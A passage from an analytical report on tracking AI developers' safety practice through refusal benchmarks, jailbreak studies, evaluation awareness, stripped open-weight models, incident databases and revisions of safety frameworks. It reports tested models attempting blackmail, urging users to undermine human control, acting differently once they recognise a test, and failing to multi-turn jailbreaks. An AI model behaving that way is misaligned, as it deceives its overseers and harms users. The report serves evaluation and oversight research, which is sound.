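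The safety scores behind the index are more informative. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On another, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the time. In a test against 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. Concordia AI assesses loss-of-control risk partly through an honesty test, reasoning that a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on that test, and 30% scored below 50.

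In May 2026 the platform's first-quarter report found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. This finding is better evidence of direction than the three government assessments because it comes from repeated monitoring of many developers. The improvement suggests that developers had not cut back on all kinds of safety work. Safety against loss of control had not eroded either, but its stagnation widens the safety deficit if models became more capable in the meantime.

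By August, Concordia AI was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This could have happened even if safeguards had improved. If, for example, a risk index were capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests a model answers, a model with a capability of 20 that answers half of them would score 10. A successor with a capability of 60 that answers 40% would score 24, more than twice as high, despite its better safeguards.

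Part of the August rise may come from a change in measurement. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, between the two updates, and this may have changed the tests or the scale. The severalfold rise is also far larger than the first year's 17–50%. An observer should treat the rise as a trend only for models that the platform scored the same way before and after the change.

### How many questions are enough

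A refusal test on 30 requests, the number in CAISI's cyber set, can detect only large changes. If a developer's old model answers 3 of the 30 and its new one answers 7, the rate of compliance has more than doubled, from 10% to 23%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{30} + \frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{30}} \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5 percentage points. The rise of 13 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 32. Two models with identical safeguards would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

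Using the same 30 requests for both models helps somewhat, because a request that is hard for one model to refuse is often hard for the other. But even in the clearest case, where the new model answers the same three requests as the old one plus four more, chance is still a reasonable explanation. If the safeguards have not changed, each of the four differences was equally likely to go either way, and all four will go in the same direction one time in eight.

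If the old model answered 3 of the 30 requests, the new one would have to answer at least 11 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. To detect a true rise from 10% to 23% four times in five, a tester needs about 120 requests per model, and to detect a rise from 10% to 15% equally often, about 680. Asking each of the 30 requests ten times is not a substitute for using more requests, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which requests are in the set.

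Extreme results need the same caution. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks, but a model that refuses such tasks 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of ten.

A tester who picks the best of many jailbreaks also tends to overstate its success rate. If 30 jailbreaks each had a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tried them all on 30 requests, the most successful would typically work on about 7, so the tester would report a rate of 23% instead of 10%. CAISI guards against this in its hijacking test by choosing the best public attack on one set of cases and measuring its success on another.

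### Why testers disagree about the same model

CAISI found GLM-5.2 more robust than the other Chinese models it tested. But in the same month, F5 Labs scored GLM-5.2 at 46.58 on an index of resistance to common jailbreaks and planted instructions, far below Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 81.13 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at 73.80. F5 sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding models vulnerable, but that would not explain why it ranked GLM-5.2 below other Chinese models.

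The choice of comparison models may explain part of the disagreement. CAISI's group included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, while the Chinese models that did best in F5 Labs' tests came from Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi. The choice of attacks matters too. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 31 on F5's first index but 89.81 on its second, which measures resistance to long attacks on AI agents.

Testers also disagree about what counts as safe. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, runs China's best-known official safety benchmark. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk, according to *ChinAI #351*. CAISI, by contrast, counts political censorship against a model. If CAICT's sensitive categories include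 politics, as Chinese content rules do, a model that avoids political subjects could score well with CAICT and badly with CAISI. The two may be converging on other dangers, though. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026.

Testers can help detect a decline in safeguards even if they disagree about how safe a particular model is. If CAISI and F5 Labs each found that Z.ai's next model did worse than GLM-5.2 on their own tests, that would be strong evidence that Z.ai's safeguards had weakened, however far apart the two testers' scores were. Comparing last year's score from one tester with this year's score from another could be misleading, because their tests differ.

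### What the weights leave out

Some of a developer's most important safeguards are outside the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that monitoring users, filtering their requests and banning offenders all depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't apply these measures to every copy, and others can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In UK AISI's tests, safeguards barely impeded either GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro.

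A model's hosted and downloaded versions can behave very differently. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning on, and tested the published weights on another company's servers, with no filter and the reasoning off.

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
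| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Runs with blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

This is one person's audit, and because it changed the filter and the reasoning together, it can't show how much each contributed. But it does show how easily a tester could mistake a difference in setup for a decline. Anyone who tested the service one year and the weights the next would report a collapse in Moonshot's safety practice, even if the model hadn't changed. The service's filter also returned nothing for most of the harmless requests, which makes the product worse but raises its refusal rate on a safety test.

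Models available only as a hosted service are harder to test, because the developer can change them or cut off the tester's access. After Agarwal sent OpenAI's models questions from a standard benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge, the company revoked his access for prohibited biological use. He found no sign that the revocation had affected his results. The episode suggests that OpenAI's monitoring works, but it can also stop outsiders from measuring the company's safeguards.

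Tests of released models do not show how carefully a developer tests its unreleased models, how well it protects them from theft, or what its staff and agents do with them. A developer could release a well-behaved model while using a far stronger one internally with no safeguards. An observer who has only the weights should mark these parts of the baseline "unknown".

### Training to the test

A developer can train its model to refuse the exact requests in public jailbreaks and benchmarks, or those requests may end up in the training data by accident because they are on the internet. Either way, the model's score improves more than its safeguards do. A private test can reveal the difference. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept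 private. Similarly, if refusals rise from one model to the next on a public set of requests but not on a private one, the developer has probably not improved its safeguards much.

Private tests don't help if the model can recognise that it is being tested. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*, and it may change how the model behaves. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's reasoning transcripts from staged scenarios, and in every one the model had written that it was in a test. It named Anthropic in 53 of them, and in 42 it named the published experiment on "agentic misalignment" that the test came from.

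Recognising a test did not reliably make Kimi K3 behave well. With the published weights, it identified a staged murder scenario as a test in 98% of runs and never misbehaved. It identified a blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs but still attempted blackmail in about a quarter of runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six other open-weight models, including two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and found that all six distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally. But according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), detecting a test is only weakly linked to acting differently in open-weight models.

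A model's awareness that it may be being tested could mislead an observer most easily about refusal rates. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a study by UK AISI and the research company Goodfire, in which models mentioned a possible test in about 3–6% of their responses and refused 3–18 percentage points more often in those responses. Some models mention tests much more often than others. On the same 6,735 safety prompts, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test in 21% of its responses and Qwen3-32B in 8%.

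Awareness inflates the overall refusal rate by roughly the share of responses that show it multiplied by the increase in the refusal rate among those responses. If that increase is 18 percentage points, awareness adds about one point to the overall rate when 5% of responses show it and nine points when 50% do. If the share rose from 5% to 50% between model generations, the refusal rate could therefore rise by about eight points without any better safeguards, enough to hide a decline larger than the six-point threshold in the example baseline.

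The effect is probably smaller than eighteen points for most models, because blatantly harmful prompts tend to provoke both a refusal and a remark about testing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tried to isolate the effect in Qwen3-32B by having the model continue its reasoning with such a remark either left in or cut out. A remark that the user was testing the model's safety raised refusals by only about four points. The paper also found that the model complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of safety. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer.

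Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't necessarily reveal how it behaves with real users. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units of the network) in Alibaba's QwQ-32B whose activity differed most when the model was remarking on a test. They then fixed those neurons at their average level for the rest of the model's reasoning. The remarks almost disappeared and the model refused fewer harmful requests, but the missing remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also push the model towards refusing. A tester who suppresses awareness this way may disable part of the model's safeguard against harmful requests, and would then report a weakness that ordinary users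 never encounter.

A model's awareness of being tested can also grow without anyone intending it. OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 are research models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes intermediate versions from each stage of training. They differ only in that OLMo-3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that this extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being tested. If other developers' models respond in the same way, longer training could raise a refusal score without any extra safety work.

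Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, which Anthropic attempts with *Petri 2.0* (2026), an automated auditing tool. They can also look for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't write this down. Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* does this using the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, and tries the method on Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. The simplest precaution is to record the rate of evaluation awareness next to every refusal rate, and to distrust a rise in refusals if awareness has also risen. Sometimes testers should withhold a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

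### Choosing what to release

Developers decide which models outsiders can test, and when. A company that publishes the weights of its best-behaved models and withholds the others will appear to improve steadily to anyone who tests only the published ones. Observers should therefore record which models the developer held back in each generation, and rely less on the test results as the share of models they can test shrinks.

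Staged release, in which the developer offers a model as a service before publishing its weights, is often a sensible precaution because it leaves time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. Z.ai took this precaution when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3. But staged release can also limit early outside tests to the hosted model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the British and American institutes, which published their assessment on 23 July, had to test the hosted model. A series that mixes such early results with later tests of the weights would show changes caused only by the switch from hosted model to weights.

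A developer can also reduce a dangerous ability before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company deleted cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve its general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

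Removing cyber data from training is real safety work, and for an open-weight model it may last longer than training the model to refuse. Someone who strips out the refusals regains access to whatever the model learned, but would have to train it on new cyber data, at some cost, to add what was left out. A refusal test would miss this benefit. If K3.1 Pro complies with a request to help with an attack but its help doesn't work, the test scores it the same as a model whose help does. A developer that moved its effort from refusals to data removal could even appear to be neglecting safety while its models became safer. Testers therefore need to measure whether the help would work as well as whether the model offers it.

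The measure's effect was also small compared with the growth in the model's abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's predecessor scored 33% on the same kind of test. Without the deletions, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The deletions reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot's safety practice improved in this respect, but the model it released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

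All these figures come from Moonshot. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out at the launch that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Anyone with the weights can test the model's hacking ability, but the 90.5% is harder to confirm because it comes from a version without the deletions.

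## Counting jailbreaks, stripped models and incidents in public use

Most news about the misuse of AI mixes up three quantities: how easily a model's safeguards fail in a test, how many jailbreaks are in circulation, and how much harm people do with the model. These can move in opposite directions. A developer might make its model twice as hard to jailbreak in a year when its users grow tenfold. More people would then try to jailbreak it, so more jailbreaks might appear on forums and more harm might follow, even though the developer's safety practice had improved.

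Only a jailbreak test measures the developer's work directly, because the tester can hold the attacker's effort fixed while the model changes. The number of jailbreaks in circulation also depends on how many people look for them and whether they share what they find. Harm depends on all of these factors, and on what attackers want and how well their targets defend themselves.

### How easily models break in tests

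In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then ran multi-turn attacks, in which an automated attacker adapts its messages during a conversation. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
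| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 26% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6% | 40% |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 48% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 13% | 86% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |

The results show no clear divide by country, and the ranking depends on the test. Gemma came fifth on single prompts but first on multi-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety explains this. But Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, and a model that loses track of a long conversation may simply be unable to give harmful help.

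Cisco's newer study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 closed models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, single prompts succeeded 18% of the time and multi-turn attacks 73%, while Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the multi-turn success rate by 45 percentage points. As with Kimi K3, a change of settings could be mistaken for a change in safety practice. The two Cisco studies don't show a trend, because their models and prompts differ.

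The non-profit FAR.AI found an even larger gap between plain requests and attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made plainly. They then tried three attacks, which took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and at least 98% of attempts succeeded in every domain they tested. The quickest attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged.

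DeepSeek released a new model without fixing a published weakness in an older one. This is good evidence of a safety deficit but not of declining safety practice, since the older model had the same weakness.

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several developers' models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced red-teamer. They called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattacks.

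The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

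FAR.AI also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3, and observers need this kind of comparison to detect erosion. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have strengthened its biology safeguards without doing the same elsewhere, and a single score for the whole model would have hidden this.

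### How long an expert needs

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, it reported tests for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for the first in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

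The increase is evidence that some safeguards have improved, but it doesn't show who improved them, because UK AISI did not name the models. It also comes from one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

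UK AISI had not listed a second edition of its report by late October 2026, and the newest figures concern cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The earlier figure of seven hours was for a different kind of misuse, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 does not show a decline.

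FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 when it tested the model about two months after release. OpenAI's updates may partly explain why UK AISI's result was different. But FAR.AI also used a fixed list of attacks, with none that adapt to the model's responses, while UK AISI's experts developed an attack for this system. A clean result on the leaderboard therefore rules out attacks that take little effort, but skilled attackers might still succeed within a few hours.

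The time experts need to break a model can also fall because attackers have improved. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team with that method might break next year's model faster than last year's even if the safeguards were identical. In the fairest comparison, the same team attacks the old and new models in the same month. Half the experts start with each model, so that the same one isn't always attacked second, after the experts have learned from the other.

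### Jailbreaks that people share

The number of jailbreak prompts posted on forums and social media is a poor measure of a model's safeguards. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, so one person could post a thousand prompts that exploit a single weakness. Nobody knows how many people tried to jailbreak the model or how often they failed, so the count can't be converted into a success rate. A popular model will also attract more attempts than an obscure one with worse safeguards.

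How many jailbreaks researchers share also depends on the rules they face. Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies and that legal protections for researchers may not clearly apply. If a developer promised not to take action against researchers, more of them would publish jailbreaks for its models. A simple count would then rise, making an improvement in the developer's practice look like a decline.

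Measuring how long published jailbreaks keep working is more useful than counting them. An observer could take 50 published jailbreaks and, with the developer's permission, retest them each month on its current model. If the developer used to block most of them within two weeks and now takes three months, its response has slowed, regardless of how many new prompts people post. The denominator is the 50 jailbreaks in the sample.

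### Stripped copies of open models

Anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its trained refusals and publish the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models stripped this way on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. Deleting the original upload of a stripped model does little to make it unavailable, because copies can remain online.

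The number of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after someone released a tool in late 2025 that can strip a model with a single command. The tool works on many developers' models, so the rise is not evidence that any particular developer became less careful.

The share of new stripped models and copies that were based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 80% of the Chinese total. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models among the people who strip them. To look for a change in Alibaba's practice, an observer would at least need to divide the number of stripped Qwen models by the total number of modified Qwen models.

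An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 stripped models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The 70% difference between that figure and the 3,471 originals counted a year later is not reliable evidence of a fall, because the earlier study used a different search method and 10a Labs counted compressed copies separately. The earlier study also reported an average of 15,461 downloads per stripped model. Downloads are a closer measure of use than the number of models, but one download may serve thousands of people or none.

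Trends in the use of stripped models can differ from trends in their supply. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend stripped models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate months before the one-command tool appeared, at the same time as improvements in software that makes models easy to install.

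Removing training data, as Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro, limits what a stripped copy can do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted evidence that filtering harmful topics from training data prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it called such techniques immature overall. In October 2026, UK AISI found that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. Testing how much dangerous help each new model's stripped copies can give would therefore reveal more about the developer's work than counting the copies.

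### Incidents and the missing denominator

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. The monitor's monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

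Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, so its totals depend on press attention as well as on harm. They also depend on how many people use AI. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* interprets the rise as a sign of wider use. A simple formula separates these influences:

$$R = U \times h \times p,$$

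where $R$ is the number of recorded incidents, $U$ the number of users, $h$ the number of incidents per user and $p$ the share of incidents that end up in the database.

Suppose 100 million people use AI in the first year and cause 1,000 incidents, of which the database records 200. The next year, the number of users triples to 300 million and recorded incidents double to 400. Whether AI has become safer per user depends on what share of the second year's incidents the database recorded.

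| Share recorded in second year | Actual incidents | Incidents per million users | Change from first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as before | 2,000 | 6.7 | Down by a third |
| 40%, after more press attention | 1,000 | 3.3 | Down by two-thirds |
| 10%, after journalists lose interest | 4,000 | 13.3 | Up by a third |

A government preparing for harm should care about the total, which doubles in the first row even though the rate per user falls. An observer of safety practice should care more about the rate, though it depends only partly on what the developer does. Recorded incidents would probably rise with use whether or not safety practice had eroded, so a rise in the yearly count is weak evidence of erosion, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

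A survey gives a clearer denominator. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations whether they had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that said yes, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, so affected organisations seem to have had more incidents each. The organisations surveyed mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the survey also provides little evidence about developers' safety practice.

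The cause of an incident is often more informative than the number of incidents. Stanford HAI describes scammers who used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong, a case that doesn't point to a failure by any particular developer. xAI's Grok produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler in July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters, which is direct evidence that xAI weakened a safeguard. Each case adds one to an incident count, as would the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

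### Scores that improve without better safeguards

A developer can improve its score by blocking only the exact prompts that people have published. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they mostly rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them. Rewriting them serves the same purpose as keeping a test private.

A model can also score better by refusing more of everything, as Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3 did when its filter blocked most harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones, and its successor refuses 90 and 35. The safety score rises by half, but the gap between the two rates stays at 55 points, so the new model is hardly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Every jailbreak score should therefore appear with the model's refusal rate for harmless requests.

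Graders make mistakes as well, for example by counting an answer as a success when it sounds willing but contains nothing useful. FAR.AI's automated graders checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful content they were looking for. The team compared the graders' verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real ones. If a share $s$ of attacks really succeeds, graders with these error rates would report

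$$0.764\,s + 0.023\,(1 - s).$$

The reported success rate is 39% when half of all attacks actually succeed and 3% when only 1% do. In the second case, three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. A well-defended model whose score rises from 1% to 3% may therefore not have changed. This problem affects FAR.AI's own counts less, because an attack counts as a universal jailbreak only if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

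FAR.AI's graders did not check whether answers were accurate. This matters less for the strongest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaking does little to reduce these models' abilities. For weaker models, a tester should have experts check a sample of the answers.

Field counts miss a lot in some countries and languages. The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and the Stanford and McKinsey survey had no responses from China. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee, and limits on the searches it did run cut off many results in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A low count for a Chinese developer may therefore reflect how little English-speaking observers see. Counts can also rise because coverage improves. If a database hired its first Chinese-speaking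 editor, its count of incidents in China would probably jump that year, so an observer should record changes in coverage alongside the counts.

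## Reading system cards, red-team reports and safety policies

A developer's own documents are easy to collect, but a company that wants to look careful can claim to be careful whether or not it is. The documents are better evidence when an observer compares them with what the same company published before. A developer can revise its policy at any time, but it can't hide the changes if outsiders have kept a copy of the earlier version.

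A *silent revision* is a material change to a safety framework that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes are, using public documents and a method that a patient reader could repeat.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

1. Save every version of the document, along with any change log, announcement or marked-up copy that the developer publishes with it. Compute a *hash* of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
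2. Match each commitment in the old text to its counterpart in the new one, then look for new commitments that had no counterpart. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may".
3. Mark each commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new.
4. For each material change, read only the developer's account of the revision and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

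The hash shows when a developer has replaced a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most corrected typos or links, but by late March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework, under the same version number, with a text that no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones.

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is a material weakening, but moving a paragraph is not. A commitment missing from one policy may have moved to another, so the observer should check the developer's other policies before marking it as removed.

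In the last step, a change is *announced* if the developer's account makes both the change and its direction clear. It is *partly announced* if the account mentions the subject but not what happened to it, as when a company writes that it has "adjusted" its review schedule. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate then has a strict and a lenient form:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{\text{silent} + \text{partly announced}}{\text{all material changes}}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{\text{silent}}{\text{all material changes}} .$$

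If a revision makes 20 material changes, and the developer announces 8, partly announces 5 and doesn't mention 7, the strict rate of unannounced changes is 60% (12 in 20) and the lenient rate is 35% (7 in 20). The strict rate is higher because it counts partly announced changes as unannounced.

The rate depends on how finely the observer divides the text. If one of the seven silent changes dropped three tests and the observer counted each test separately, there would be 22 changes, and the strict rate would rise to 64% even though the developer had done nothing different. The observer should decide what counts as one change before starting, and compare only revisions divided in the same way.

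### How often developers leave changes out

Zhu collected safety frameworks from twelve developers, seven of which have published at least two versions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Four of the pairs are from xAI, which never published an account of its changes, so Zhu calculated the silent revision rate from the other eight pairs, which contain 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were silent on the strict count (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient count.

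The table gives examples of what a reader of the company's own account would and would not have learned.

| Developer and date of new version | Earlier commitment | New version | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A danger threshold at AI progress of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partly; the company wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
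| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | Partly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keep a list of further abilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | No |
| xAI, June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a named test | Acceptance criteria without a number | No account published |
| Naver, July 2026 | Evaluate models quarterly, or sooner after a sixfold improvement | Separate criteria for context, use and impact | Yes |

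Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, that share would fall to 48% of all material changes. Neither figure is weighted by the importance of each commitment. For example, Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments but dropped a rule against releasing high-risk models.

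On the strict count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, in which the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. On the lenient count, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So developers were hardly more likely to omit a weakening altogether than a strengthening, but they more often mentioned the subject without making clear that the commitment had become weaker.

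The coding relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude, which assisted with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed part of the result. After new runs of the model disagreed with some of the codes, Zhu re-examined 249 of the 710 rows. This cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is much more robust.

No second person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies studied. A cautious reader can accept that developers fail to announce most changes fully, but would wait for human coders before relying on differences of a few points.

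The method is of little use in China because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published frameworks to compare. Observers there have to apply the same steps to technical reports and system cards instead.

### Retreats from promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its change log did not mention the change. A narrower promise to pause training remained until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with a promise to delay development if it had a significant lead over competitors. This time, Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

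Other companies made similar changes and announced them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

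These cases show that the silent revision rate doesn't measure how serious a revision is, so a company that openly abandons its most important commitment scores better than one that makes ten trivial edits without announcing them.

Clauses that depend on competitors can also weaken standards across an industry. If each company allows itself 10% more risk than its riskiest competitor, and the companies take turns revising their policies, the accepted risk will be 61% higher after five revisions. No company would have broken its own policy, and each could say it had moved only slightly beyond the others.

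In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms everyone can verify. An observer should record them as new, conditional promises, not as a return to the old ones.

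### Backsliding or learning

A developer may weaken a commitment because it no longer wants to do the work, or because it has learned that the commitment was a bad one. Anthropic gave a version of the second explanation in 2026, when it wrote that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable". This is a reasonable aim, because the companies wrote their first frameworks for models that did not yet exist, and some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong. A modest commitment that a company keeps may also protect people better than an ambitious one it would break under pressure.

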